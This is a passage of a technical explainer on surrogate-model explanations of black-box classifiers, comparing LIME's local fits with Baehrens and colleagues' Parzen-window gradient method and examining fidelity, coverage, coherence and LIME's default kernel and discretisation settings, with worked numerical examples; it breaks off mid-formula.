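# Local explanations from a global approximation of a black-box model

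## Explaining one prediction through a simpler model

A black-box model is a predictive model whose users can supply inputs and read outputs, but either cannot see its workings or cannot understand them. Examples include a random forest of a thousand decision trees and a deep neural network. One common way to explain such a model is to build a simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate. The surrogate might be a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms. It is fitted to the black-box model's outputs rather than to the true labels in the data, so a good surrogate reproduces the black-box model's mistakes, such as classifying a husky as a wolf.

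Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know why. An analyst can fit a simpler surrogate model across all possible applicants, then examine only the part relevant to this one. Alternatively, the analyst can fit the surrogate only to applicants who resemble this one. To describe the whole model using this local approach, the analyst has to combine many such explanations.

Write f for the black-box model and g for the surrogate. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, state both kinds of fitting as one problem:

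g* = argmin over g in G of (1/|X|) · Σ S(g(z), f(z)), with the sum running over all z in X

Here G is a family of models simple enough to read, S measures the error between two outputs, and X is a set of inputs. The formula for a global surrogate differs from that for a local one only in the choice of X. For a global surrogate, X is the training data or another sample that represents the inputs well. For a local surrogate, X is a neighbourhood of the input that needs explaining.

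A global surrogate has a practical advantage because it needs only one round of queries to the black-box model. After that, each explanation just requires looking up the right part of g. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) point out in *GLEAMS* that a local method starts again with every new example, and that the best-known one generates 5,000 new data points each time and queries the black-box model on all of them.

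### LIME's objective

That best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the inputs and outputs of f, so it works on any classifier or regression model. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025. Its explanation of the prediction at x is the solution of

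ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

G is again the family of readable models. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees and rule lists as candidates but use linear models throughout, so g is a weighted sum and its weights are the explanation.

The surrogate g can use different inputs from f. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while g uses a string of zeros and ones that records which words of the text are present. For an image, the zeros and ones record which patches of similar pixels (superpixels) are visible and which are greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues write x′ for the readable version of x. For an altered copy of x, they write z for the version that f uses and z′ for the readable version.

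The term π_x(z) is a weight that falls as z moves away from x:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02. With a very large σ, all the weights approach 1, and LIME in effect fits a global surrogate to the copies it has generated.

L adds up the squared errors of the surrogate with those weights:

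L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Finally, Ω(g) penalises the surrogate's complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues impose a hard limit by setting the penalty to zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for any other. Christoph Molnar notes in the chapter *LIME* of his online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* that, in practice, LIME optimises only the loss and the user has to choose the complexity beforehand. A larger K can let the surrogate follow f more closely, but it makes the explanation harder to read.

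### How LIME computes an explanation

In an example from Molnar's chapter, a deep decision tree classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99.

LIME first perturbs the input. For text, it deletes words at random, producing a set of altered comments, each with its string of seven zeros and ones. For tables of numbers, the standard software instead draws new values for each column from a normal distribution. LIME then queries the black-box model on every altered copy. Of the five copies printed in the chapter, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the two that keep the word "channel!" and 0.17 to the three that lack it.

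The chapter then weights each copy by its proximity to the original, measured as the share of words it keeps. A copy missing one word out of seven has a weight of 0.86, and a copy missing three has a weight of 0.57.

The fourth step selects K features with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is zero. As LIME lowers the penalty, features enter the model one after another, and it stops when K have entered. With K = 1, LIME selects "channel!", because that feature alone separates the high probabilities from the low ones in the five copies.

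Lasso shrinks the weights of the features it keeps, so LIME uses it only to choose features and then computes their final weights by weighted least squares. On the five copies this gives 0.17 + 0.82 · [channel! is present], which reproduces all five outputs exactly. A real run uses thousands of copies. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction from Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

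Another of their examples shows how such a list of words can be useful. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction consisted largely of words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", a word from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

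We can infer a fault in the classifier from the list of words only if g behaves like f around that post. Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons it may not. First, the readable features may be unable to express what f does. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the tone of the entire picture, which no list of visible patches captures. Second, f may be so nonlinear, even close to x, that no linear model fits. They suggest estimating how accurately g matches f on the perturbed copies and showing the user that estimate along with the explanation.

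### Local and global fidelity

Fidelity is the closeness of g to f, and it always refers to some set of inputs. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as the expected squared error

F(f, g, N_x) = E[(g(z) − f(z))²], with z drawn from N_x

where N_x is a probability distribution concentrated around x. Lower values are better. Global fidelity has the same formula, with z drawn from the distribution of all inputs.

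For example, suppose the black-box model is f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, with all inputs equally likely, and the prediction to explain is f(0.8) = 0.64. The neighbourhood is the interval from 0.7 to 0.9. The surrogate must be a straight line, and its slope, the change in output per unit of x, is the explanation. We can compare three such lines, each fitted by least squares on a different interval.

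| Interval of the fit | Surrogate g(x) | Slope | Mean squared error in the window | Mean squared error on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.333 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| [0, 1] | x − 0.167 | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.67 |
| [0.7, 0.9] | 1.6x − 0.637 | 1.6 | 0.000009 | 1.88 |

The best line for the whole interval is flat, because the falling half of the parabola cancels the rising half. As an explanation of the prediction at 0.8, it wrongly implies that x has no influence. Raising x from 0.8 to 0.85 raises the true output by 0.0825. The line from the window predicts a rise of 0.08, the line from [0, 1] predicts 0.05, and the flat line predicts none. Over all inputs, the order of accuracy reverses, and the line that is nearly perfect in the window is the least accurate.

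The test needs to cover a neighbourhood of x because lines with different slopes can both be accurate at x itself. At 0.8, the line from [0, 1] gives 0.633 and the line from the window gives 0.643. Both are within 0.01 of the true value, though their slopes are 1 and 1.6. Some studies score explanations only at x, which Plumb and colleagues consider potentially misleading because it leaves out how well the explanation carries over to nearby inputs.

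Squared errors also depend on the units of f. Many studies therefore report the coefficient of determination, R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compute on the perturbed copies:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ(f(z) − f̄)²

with f̄ the average output of f on those copies. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. A negative value means that g does worse than a constant equal to f̄. In the window around 0.8 the three lines score about −11, 0.85 and 0.999. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give a version in which every term carries a proximity weight, as in LIME's own loss.

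For classifiers that output only a label, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) measures local fidelity as the accuracy with which g reproduces the labels of f inside a ball of fixed radius around x. A poor explanation can score well on this measure. If we call an output above 0.25 positive, the parabola becomes a classifier that labels every input in the window positive. The flat line at 0.333 does the same, so it scores 100% in the window while giving x no influence. Label agreement is informative only where the neighbourhood contains inputs of both classes.

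### Coverage and coherence

Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation, or a set of explanations, applies. If the explanations of x₁, …, x_m hold in the neighbourhoods N₁, …, N_m, their coverage is

P(z lies in N₁ or N₂ or … or N_m), with z drawn from the distribution of all inputs

The window around 0.8 covers 10% of the interval from −1 to 1, the line from [0, 1] applies to 50%, and the flat line applies to all of it. Ten windows side by side would also cover the whole interval, each with an error of 0.000009. Together, their lines would be far more accurate than any single line, but the user would have to read ten slopes instead of one.

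Coverage defined this way includes an input even if the surrogate is wrong there. Yao and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, the fraction of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable. If "acceptable" means an error of at most 0.01 in the output, the flat line is acceptable on 1.7% of inputs and the line fitted in the window on 11.5%, slightly more than the share of inputs in that window.

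Coherence is the degree to which explanations of different inputs agree where both apply. For two explained inputs u and v with surrogates g_u and g_v, a natural measure of disagreement is

E[(g_u(z) − g_v(z))²], with z drawn from the overlap of N_u and N_v

and coherence is high when this is small. If both explanations come from one global surrogate then g_u and g_v are the same function, and the disagreement is exactly zero. Local surrogates offer no such guarantee. Explain the parabola at 0.8 and again at 0.9, each time with a window of 0.1 on either side, and the slopes are 1.6 and 1.8. Between 0.8 and 0.9, where both windows apply, a user has two different answers to the same question. The outputs of the two lines barely differ there, though, with a mean squared disagreement of about 0.00003.

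The measures in the literature mostly compare the explanations themselves instead of their outputs. Plumb and colleagues define stability as the expected squared distance between the explanation at x and the explanations at nearby inputs. If the explanation is the slope alone, this is about 0.013 for the window around 0.8. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define regularity as the average cosine similarity between the feature weights at x and those at each of its k nearest neighbours in the data. (They reserve "stability" for the agreement between repeated runs at the same input, which can differ because of random sampling.) Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the weights, which for a single feature is just the sign. The slopes at 0.8 and 0.9 therefore get the maximum score of 1. The slopes at 0.05 and −0.05, which are 0.1 and −0.1, get −1, although the two lines disagree in their overlap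 by the same 0.00003 as before. That score is also outside the range of 0 to 1 that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos state for their index.

These scores mean little without a measure of fidelity. The slope of x² changes between 0.8 and 0.9, so accurate explanations at those two points must differ. A method that returned the flat line everywhere would show no disagreement despite being inaccurate.

### Which fit should come first

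A weak global model is a global surrogate that someone uses to explain single predictions even though it is too simple to be accurate everywhere. The flat line is an extreme case. A less extreme one joins the line from [0, 1] to its mirror image on [−1, 0]. This two-piece surrogate has a mean squared error of only 0.0056 over all inputs. Its explanation at 0.8 has the right sign, but its slope is 1 and the true slope is 1.6. All the inputs between 0 and 1 share that explanation, although its slope is wrong for most of them.

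Ribeiro and colleagues argue for the opposite order of work, and they do not use the phrase "weak global model". They think a complex model is easier to approximate near one input than everywhere, and they call the local problem "the much more feasible task". They grant that a globally faithful surrogate would also be locally faithful, a claim that needs some qualification, but they consider it infeasible to build a surrogate for a complex model that is both globally faithful and readable.

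For the parabola, the best line on an interval of half-width h has a mean squared error of (4/45) · h⁴ within that interval. This is 0.089 for h = 1 (the flat line), 0.0056 for h = 0.5 (the two-piece surrogate) and 0.000009 for h = 0.1. Halving the interval divides the error by sixteen. Any smooth function behaves in much the same way once the interval is small enough, so a very simple g can be enough for a method that is free to shrink its neighbourhood.

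The argument is weaker for functions that jump, as the output of a decision tree does, and it depends on the neighbourhood being small. In LIME, the kernel width sets the neighbourhood's size, and Molnar knows of no good general rule for choosing it. Knab and colleagues treat poor locality and poor fidelity as closely linked problems, because the surrogate is fitted to the wrong data when the copies do not represent the surroundings of x. Each explanation also covers only one neighbourhood, so a user who wants to judge the whole model needs many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues supply a companion method, SP-LIME, that picks a small and varied set.

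Between the two orders lies a family of mixtures, which Yao and colleagues write as

g(x) = Σ w_k(x) · g_k(x), with weights w_k(x) that are never negative and add up to 1

Each g_k is a simple model for one part of the input space, and the weights determine which of them applies at x. An analyst can build such a surrogate by splitting a global fit until every piece is accurate, or by merging similar local fits. Yao and colleagues advise anyone who has both a local and a global surrogate to report where the two disagree and to flag the regions where the global one is unreliable.

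Nobody can draw the curve for a model with thousands of inputs, so the case for fitting locally has to rest on experiment. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a method that approximates the whole classifier using a kernel estimate and takes its explanations from the gradient.

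## A kernel estimate of the whole classifier, read through its gradient

The kernel method is older than LIME. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) explains a label by the direction the input would have to move to change the label. When a classifier outputs a smooth probability, this direction comes from the gradient of the probability, which consists of its slope along each feature. A feature with a steep slope strongly influences the probability at that input, and the sign of the slope gives the direction of the influence.

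Many classifiers have no usable slope. A nearest-neighbour classifier outputs only a label, which stays constant until the input crosses a boundary, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. A support vector machine computes a score before it picks a label, but with a Gaussian kernel the score tends to zero far from the data. On the outer side of a cluster of positive examples, the score falls as the input moves further from the negative ones, so its slope has the wrong sign. Baehrens and colleagues instead fit a global surrogate that outputs a smooth probability, and take the gradient of that probability.

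### From labels to a gradient

Their surrogate uses Parzen windows, a standard way to estimate a probability density by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding the bumps up. Let x₁, …, x_n be the training inputs and f(x_i) the labels that the black-box model gives them. Leaving out a constant that cancels later, the bump is

k(u) = exp(−‖u‖² / (2σ²))

and the surrogate's probability of class c at x is

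p_c(x) = [Σ k(x − x_i) over all i with f(x_i) = c] / [Σ k(x − x_i) over all i]

This is a weighted vote among the training inputs, in which the nearest ones count most. The surrogate g outputs the class with the highest p_c. The kernel width σ does the same job as in LIME, apart from the factor of 2, but here a single value serves the whole input space. Baehrens and colleagues choose the value that gives the fewest disagreements with the black-box model on a set of inputs z₁, …, z_m:

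σ̂ = argmin over σ of Σ I[f(z_j) ≠ g_σ(z_j)]

where I is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The explanation at z is then

ζ(z) = the gradient of 1 − p_c(x) at x = z, with c = f(z)

which is the direction in which the probability of a different label rises fastest. After the fit, a new explanation needs no further queries beyond the label of z itself.

The published formula for ζ contains several sums over the training data, but it simplifies. Write q for 1 − p_c(z), the surrogate's probability that the label is something else. Let m_same be the average of the training inputs that share the label of z, and m_other the average of the rest, both weighted by k(z − x_i). Then

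ζ(z) = q(1 − q) · (m_other − m_same) / σ²

The explanation is a vector that points from the centre of the nearby inputs with the same label towards the centre of those with other labels. Its length depends on q(1 − q), which is largest where the surrogate gives q = 1/2 and close to zero where q is near 0 or 1.

Suppose a spam filter labels a comment as spam only if it contains both "visit" and "channel". The training inputs are the four possible comments, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the last is spam. We want to explain why (1, 0), which contains "visit" alone, is legitimate. Adding "channel" would change the label and deleting "visit" would not, so a good explanation should name "channel".

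With σ = 0.5, the comment itself has a weight of 1. Its neighbours (0, 0) and (1, 1) have a weight of 0.135 each, and (0, 1) has 0.018. This gives q = 0.105, m_other = (1, 1) and m_same = (0.867, 0.016). Multiplying the difference by q(1 − q)/σ² = 0.376 gives ζ = (0.050, 0.370), so "channel" has about seven times the influence of "visit". Other widths give different results:

| σ | Labels reproduced | Slope for "visit" | Slope for "channel" |
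|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.050 | 0.370 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 0.000002 | 0.005 |

At σ = 1 the surrogate misclassifies the spam comment as legitimate, so the selection rule rejects that width. The rule does not distinguish between 0.5 and 0.25, although the slope for "channel" is about 70 times smaller at 0.25. A very large σ gives all four comments equal weight. The arrow then runs between the unweighted averages of the two classes, and both words get the same slope. Every legitimate comment would get the same arrow, whatever words it contained.

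Baehrens and colleagues compared kernel widths when explaining a support vector machine on two-dimensional data. The width that best matched the machine's labels produced arrows along the class boundaries and zero vectors inside the classes. A larger width also produced arrows inside the classes, which they consider more useful in practice even though the surrogate follows the classifier less closely. When the width was too large, the arrows pointed in only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way. An analyst who wants to explain an input well inside a class may therefore have to accept a less faithful surrogate.

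Because the surrogate learns only from labels, two classifiers that agree on every label receive identical explanations. The arrows at z would be the same even if one classifier gave its label a probability barely above the alternatives and the other gave it a probability near 1.

The LIME paper calls the method global, whereas a survey, *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), lists what appears to be the same method under local approximation. Both descriptions have some basis, since the method uses the same width and training inputs for every explanation, but the inputs near z dominate the vote at z.

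### What the original experiments tested

The first test used 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements. A nearest-neighbour classifier separated the species *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, with four errors on 50 test flowers. The best-fitting surrogate had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%. The arrows pointed towards larger petals for setosa flowers and towards smaller petals for virginica flowers. Baehrens and colleagues interpreted this to mean that setosa flowers are not versicolor because their petals are too small, while virginica flowers have petals that are too large. A global surrogate can therefore give opposite explanations of the same label for different inputs, which a single ranking of the features for the whole model could not do.

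The second test used far more features. A support vector machine learned to tell handwritten twos from eights in 256-pixel images, with 100 images for training and 100 for testing. The surrogate disagreed with it on 2% of the test images, which shows that Parzen windows can reproduce labels in 256 dimensions. To check the arrows, Baehrens and colleagues added each one to its image in equal steps and looked at the resulting digits. Some twos gained the missing strokes of an eight, but other digits never reached the opposite class, and the arrows were less pronounced on the test images than on the training images. It is harder to say whether the arrows match the classifier's own sensitivities, because Baehrens and colleagues judged them by eye.

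Their most persuasive experiment uses the gradient of the classifier itself, without Parzen windows. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which does supply a smooth probability, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures, and they computed the gradient on 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive slopes. Five substructures known to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142 by mean slope. The gradients were also consistent with the known fact that epoxides make most compounds, but not steroids, more likely to be mutagenic. These results support gradients as explanations, but they are not evidence for the surrogate because the experiment didn't use one.

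### The comparison with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which a classifier had to label as positive or negative. They used 1,600 reviews from each set for training and 400 for testing. Each explanation listed K = 10 words. LIME drew 15,000 altered copies per explanation, and the kernel method chose the words with the largest absolute slopes. The researchers set the other parameters of both methods by cross-validation.

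In the first experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each classifier used. They measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in the explanation. LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. The kernel method's was low, which they attributed to the likely difficulty of approximating the original high-dimensional classifier. They also tested a greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the label changes. Its recall was about the same as the kernel method's on the logistic regression and much lower on the tree, where removing a single word often has no effect.

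The second experiment simulated a user deciding whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as trustworthy if it stayed the same when they removed those features from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation, struck out any untrustworthy words in it, and trusted the prediction if the linear approximation still gave the same label. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the predictions the user trusted were trustworthy, and how many of the trustworthy predictions the user trusted. In percent, averaged over 100 runs, the results were:

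| Black-box model | Kernel method, books | LIME, books | Kernel method, DVDs | LIME, DVDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 96.6 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.6 | 94.5 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| Random forest | 94.3 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| Support vector machine | 92.3 | 96.7 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

The kernel method looks much better here than in the recall test, partly because the user only needs to know whether a label would flip. An explanation can therefore omit several relevant words and still lead to the right decision.

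The scores also depend on t, the share of predictions that were trustworthy. A user who ignores the explanations and trusts every prediction gets an F1 of 2t/(1 + t). With t = 0.8 this is 89%, about the same as the kernel method's average over the eight cells. Matching LIME's average of 95.5% this way would require t = 0.91. Ribeiro and colleagues report neither t nor this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the kernel explanations contributed.

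Their two weaker baselines are even harder to compare because the user followed a stricter rule for them, rejecting a prediction if even one untrustworthy word was in the list. The greedy method scored between 45.0 and 58.1, and a random choice of ten words scored between 14.2 and 14.8. A random list of ten avoids all untrustworthy words only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the user rejected nearly every prediction explained this way.

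In a third simulation, a user had to pick the better of two random forests from their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues left the kernel method out of the plotted results because it did only slightly better than random.

### Why the kernel method fails on text

Reviews are a hard case for Parzen windows. The classifiers in the recall test took each review as a bag of words, with one feature for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose two reviews have 100 different words each. If they share 30 words, their squared distance is 140, and if they share 20, it is 160. At σ = 10, the closer review has a weight of 0.50 and the further one 0.45, so the surrogate treats them almost alike and its arrows approach the difference between the class averages. At σ = 2, the closer review has twelve times the weight of the other, and a handful of neighbours determines the estimate. All words count equally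 in this distance, including the great majority that the classifier doesn't use.

Averages over real reviews also mix up the effects of words that occur together. Suppose the classifier responds only to "awful", and reviews containing "awful" often contain "refund" too. The arrow between the two centres will have a large component for "refund". LIME deletes the words separately and queries the classifier each time, which can reveal that "refund" has no effect. A global surrogate fitted to such altered copies could have the same advantage. Baehrens and colleagues point out that an analyst can label any amount of new data with the black-box model, although they fitted their own windows to the training inputs.

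The ten-word list may have put the kernel method at a further disadvantage. A gradient can be large for a word that the review does not contain, as it was for "channel" in the spam example, while LIME considers only the words that are present. Ribeiro and colleagues say that they took the features with the largest absolute gradients, but not whether they excluded absent words. If they did not, absent words could have taken places on the list from words that the classifier had used.

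The researchers who ran this comparison had designed one of the two methods, and they chose the task and the rival estimator, though they tuned both methods and published their code and data. Their result is good evidence that Parzen windows with a single width are a poor choice for explaining text classifiers. It is much weaker evidence against global surrogates, because both black-box models in the recall test have a simple global form. A logistic regression fitted to the outputs of the sparse logistic regression could match it everywhere and would list the right words for every review. Another tree could do the same for the decision tree. Baehrens and colleagues name logistic regression as an alternative to Parzen windows.

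The gap also didn't widen as the black-box model became more complex, though it might have if the whole classifier were too complicated to approximate. In the trust test, LIME led by 1.9 points on the random forest of 1,000 trees, and by 12.6 and 9.6 points on logistic regression, the simplest of the four models. LIME's linear surrogate also suits logistic regression best, so part of the lead may come from using a linear surrogate rather than from fitting it locally.

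Choosing σ by label agreement over all inputs does not directly check the slope at any one input. Other global surrogates, such as a tree or a neural network chosen by its overall accuracy, share this weakness.

It is also unclear how local the winning method was. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a different sampling scheme for LIME, reports that LIME's altered copies often lie far from the explained input despite the proximity weights, so its surrogate can describe the model's global behaviour instead.

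## How LIME's local fit can turn into a coarse global one

LIME fits its explanation only to altered copies of the input, so the explanation depends on where those copies lie. For tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers, the software draws them from a normal distribution. According to the LIME library's documentation, the software centres this distribution on the mean of the data unless the user sets it to centre on the explained row. By default, LIME therefore explains a customer aged 80 and a customer aged 20 using rows from the same distribution, and only the proximity weights differ.

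The literature is inconsistent about these defaults. *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues) describes LIME as sampling around the explained input. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default kernel width as 0.75d, where d is the number of features, while *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 0.75. The source code, copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of d. Snyk's *How to use lime* shows the same line in an excerpt from the library's GitHub repository.

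### How the default weights behave

The code also takes the square root of the kernel that Ribeiro and colleagues published, so a copy at distance D from the explained input has the weight

w = √exp(−D²/σ²) = exp(−D²/(2σ²)), with σ = 0.75·√d

At distance σ the weight is 0.61, compared with 0.37 under the published formula. Substituting the default width gives w = exp(−D²/(1.125·d)).

Suppose the d features are independent standard normal variables and the explained input lies exactly at the mean. D² is then the sum of d squared standard normal values, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). In the weight e^(−D²/(1.125·d)), the ratio D²/(1.125·d) therefore has mean 0.89 and standard deviation 1.26/√d. As d grows, this standard deviation shrinks to zero and all the weights approach e^(−0.89) = 0.41. The surrogate therefore approaches an unweighted regression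 over the whole data distribution.

In the table, a "near" copy is closer to the input than 95% of the copies, and a "far" copy is farther than 95% of them.

| Features d | Kernel width σ | D², mean and standard deviation | Weight of a near copy | Weight of a far copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 2 ± 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10 ± 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 100 ± 14 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |

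For an input x away from the mean, the weighted copies should at least be centred on x. A formula that Garreau and von Luxburg use shows how far from x their centre is. Normally distributed samples with Gaussian weights act like samples from a second normal distribution. With standardised features and kernel width σ, its centre is x/(1 + σ²) and its variance is σ²/(1 + σ²). At the default width, the centre lies 47% of the way from the data mean to x for two features, 15% for ten and 1.7% for a hundred. The variance is 53%, 85% and 98% of the data's variance, respectively.

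If a black-box model outputs the square of the first feature and ignores the others, its output is a parabola in that feature. For normally distributed samples, the best straight line through a parabola has the parabola's slope at the centre of the samples. LIME therefore reports 47% of the true slope at x when the table has two columns, 15% when it has ten and 1.7% when it has a hundred. Adding columns that the model never uses flattens the explanation because LIME's default kernel width grows with the number of columns.

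In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) found a similar loss of detail when they tested LIME on credit data. Its explanation of a gradient boosting model with 100 variables gave almost all of them the same small importance. They attribute this to the distances between points, which become hard to tell apart in high dimensions. Asking for a shorter explanation doesn't help, because LIME applies the kernel before it selects features. They advise reducing the number of variables before training the model.

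### The effect of the default discretisation

These calculations assume that the surrogate uses the raw feature values, but by default the library divides each feature into quartiles. To make a copy, it picks a quartile for every feature at random and then draws a value within it. The surrogate is given a one for each feature where the copy is in the same quartile as the explained input, and a zero otherwise. The setting that centres the copies on the input has no effect while discretisation is on.

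Discretisation also changes the distance. D² becomes the number of features whose values fall in a different quartile from the input's, so it can't exceed d. Even the most distant copy, which differs in every feature, therefore has a weight of exp(−d/(1.125·d)) = 0.41, compared with 1 for the input itself.

The weights therefore have very little effect. About 25% of the copies share the input's quartile on any given feature. After weighting, these copies account for 34% of the total weight with two features, 27% with ten and 25.2% with a hundred.

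If we ignore the regression's penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient is the weighted average output of the copies inside the quartile minus that of the copies outside it. With many features, both averages cover practically the whole dataset, so the coefficient for income depends on the applicant's income quartile and hardly at all on their age or debts. LIME's explanation then in effect comes from a global model with four levels per feature. If income matters only for a small group of applicants, averaging over everyone else dilutes its effect in the explanation.

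### The half-moons test

Laugel and colleagues describe this as globally important features hiding locally important ones. They demonstrated it on half-moons, an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest to separate the crescents and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points in different parts of the plane. For each point, they drew the class boundary of LIME's surrogate, the line where it gives a probability of 0.5.

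LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary runs in a different direction near each point. They resembled the boundary that a single linear model would draw between the crescents. Near one of the points, the forest's boundary slopes downwards but LIME's line slopes upwards. The surrogates also matched the forest worse in small balls around the points than in large ones, whereas a local method should do the opposite. This was a favourable case for LIME, because with only two features the kernel still gives distant copies much less weight than near ones.

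They then compared three ways of fitting the surrogate on half-moons and four real datasets, each with a random forest as the black-box model. These were LIME with its default width, LIME with a smaller width tuned for each dataset, and their own method, Local Surrogate. Local Surrogate searches outwards from x in growing spheres until it finds an input with a different label. It then draws samples uniformly from a ball around that input, so they cover the nearest stretch of the class boundary.

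Each score is an area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower kernel | Samples around the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
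| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The paper is inconsistent about the radius of the balls in which the surrogates were scored. It measures radius as a fraction of the distance from x to the furthest point in the dataset. The table's caption gives 0.05 for all five datasets, but the text gives 0.2 for half-moons, so the half-moons row may not be comparable with the others.

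Narrowing the kernel closed most of the gap on half-moons, where Local Surrogate leads by only 0.01. On the real datasets it raised the score by at most 0.03, and on the tennis data it lowered the score slightly. The measure somewhat favours Local Surrogate. An AUC requires examples of both classes, so it can be computed only for balls that cross the class boundary, where Local Surrogate places its samples. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem for their measure.

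### Why a narrower kernel is not enough

Reducing the kernel width σ leaves the samples where they are but gives most of them almost no weight. In more than a few dimensions, hardly any samples still affect the fit. With d = 10 standardised features, an input at the mean and σ = 1/3, the average weight of a sampled row is (1 + 1/σ²)^(−d/2) = 10⁻⁵. LIME always includes the input itself as its first sample, with a weight of 1, while the other 4,999 rows have a total weight of about 0.05.

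By default, the library fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With so little weight on the data, the penalty dominates. If the black-box model is linear and the penalty factor is 1, the fitted slopes are only roughly 0.5% of the true ones. But with two features and the same kernel width, the sampled rows have a total weight of about 500, and the fitted slopes are about 98% of the true ones.

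Gaudel and colleagues observed this collapse when they explained a random forest trained on wine data, with discretisation switched off. At σ = 0.1, every coefficient was zero and the surrogate predicted a constant, because almost all the weight was on the explained input and a single point can't determine a slope. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines whose results they plot, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output at any σ.

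Drawing more samples can solve this problem, but it takes a lot of computation. For zero-one features, *GLIME* proves that LIME's coefficients come close to their limit once the number of samples is large enough, and the number it gives contains the factor e^(4/σ²). This factor is 55 at σ = 1 and 8.9 million at σ = 0.5. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not a minimum, but the number needed clearly rises steeply as the kernel narrows.

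With few effective samples, repeated runs can also disagree. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) warn in *Green LIME* that a feature may have a positive effect in one run and a negative effect in the next. To detect such cases, Visani and colleagues run LIME several times on the same input and compute the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs. They also compare the coefficients with a second index. As with coherence, high agreement alone is not evidence of local fidelity.

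### When the surrogate's coefficients are exact

For a linear black-box model, a local fit and a global one are the same, and any sensible method should recover the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg examined whether LIME does so when it discretises the features. They kept the quartiles but measured the true distance between rows, instead of counting the features that change quartile, and left out the ridge penalty.

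If the model is f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, the surrogate's coefficient for feature j approaches, as the number of samples grows,

β_j = a_j · (m_in − m_out)

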